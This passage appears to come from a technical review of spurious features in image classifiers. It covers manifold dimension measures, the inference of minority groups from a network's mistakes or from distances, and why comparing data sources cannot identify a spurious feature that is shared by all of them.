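The representations of all images in one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues describe these clouds by their effective dimension D, roughly the number of directions in which they spread, and their effective radius R, the size of the spread relative to the distance from the origin to the cloud's centre. A third number, the utility U, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds inefficiently. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for telling classes apart. For P classes, they determine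 how many random dimensions are needed to keep the clouds separable about half the time:

N = P·D / (U·(1 + 1/R²))

With two classes, U = 0.9 and R = 1, reducing the dimension D from 12 to 9 lowers N from about 13 to 10, so a smaller dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. But networks with low dimension and low utility did worse on new classes, and these two measures predicted performance on new classes far better than CIFAR-10 accuracy did. Chou and colleagues suggest that such networks specialise too much in features that suit their training classes.

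They then applied the measures to 20 published ImageNet designs, each available in an older version and a newer, more accurate one. In one pair, the newer version scored 79.7% on ImageNet and the older one 77.0%, but the newer version had a lower effective dimension (9.2 compared with 11.4). When both were given new output layers for recognising aircraft models, the newer version reached 23.0% accuracy and the older one 40.4%.

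When both measures favoured the same version of a design, that version performed better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. But their detailed results show that always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126. The measures' advantage over that rule was only seven comparisons, all from the one design where they favoured the newer version. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are stronger evidence.

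The measures do not predict every kind of failure. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Chou and colleagues interpret a low effective dimension as a sign that a network relies on spurious features such as backgrounds, but they did not test this.

### Groups inferred from mistakes

Other researchers try to recover the missing group labels from the data. If a network learns the spurious feature first, its early mistakes should come mostly from the minority groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how well this works. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and e the share in which the network's prediction departs from the spurious feature. Then

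minority share of the mistakes = (1 − e)(1 − ρ) / [e·ρ + (1 − e)(1 − ρ)]

In a set of 1,000 images with ρ = 0.95 and e = 0.02, the network gets 49 of the 50 minority images and 19 of the 950 majority images wrong, so 72% of its mistakes are on minority images. If e is 0.2, the share falls to 17%, because the network follows the background too loosely for its mistakes to identify the groups.

Label noise also lowers the minority's share of the apparent mistakes. Suppose the network follows the background perfectly, but 10% of the labels in every group are wrong. The network appears wrong on 95 mislabelled majority images and 45 correctly labelled minority images, so the minority accounts for only 32% of the apparent mistakes. A method that gives extra weight to mistakes would mostly train the network to fit noise.

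Garg and colleagues built a classifier that repeatedly separates the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong, and keeps this division when it makes predictions. The branches for difficult examples captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. In a set of skin photographs where patches are the spurious feature, these branches captured only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch.

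Li and colleagues infer groups from distances instead. In their simplified model, the core feature is +1 or −1 and the spurious feature is +B or −B. If B = 2 and the spurious feature matches the class in 95% of examples (ρ = 0.95), the average waterbird has a spurious value of 1.8 and a core value of 1, while the average landbird has values of −1.8 and −1. A waterbird on land has a spurious value of −2 and a core value of 1, which puts it closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird, so the distances reveal its group. The method works in this model whenever (2ρ − 1)·B² is greater than 1. B must exceed about 1.05 with a 95% match, but about 2.24 with a 60% match. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss weaker spurious features.

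A dominant spurious feature also makes it hard to tell which examples are difficult for other reasons. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that common difficulty scores can rate an ordinary bird on an unusual background as harder than an unusual bird on an ordinary one. They trained one network to follow the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first had missed, then scored every image with both. An ordinary network trained on the 10% of Waterbirds images they selected reached 91.9% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 81.2% from training on all the images with the classes weighted equally.

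### A feature shared by every source

Inferring groups requires some examples that contradict the spurious feature, and leave-one-source-out testing requires a source in which the feature relates differently to the label. If the relation is the same in every source, a model that relies on the feature does equally well on each excluded source, and the feature's retention stays near 1. Fomin notes that leaving out datasets understates the problem when they were all built in similar ways. Nikolaou's comparison of models trained on separate halves of the data would also miss such a feature.

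If two features are equally predictive at every source, no method of comparing those sources can determine which feature will stay predictive at a new one. Suppose that at each of five hospitals, a shadow on the lung and a mark left by the scanner each agree with the diagnosis 90% of the time, with independent errors. At a sixth hospital, one of the two will stop being informative. The data from the first five hospitals are the same whichever one it is, so any procedure that uses only those data must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

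Changing one feature at a time can still reveal that a model uses the mark, because it creates combinations of features that no hospital's images contained. Deciding whether the model should use the mark also requires knowing how the images were made, for instance that technicians add the mark and the disease doesn't cause it.
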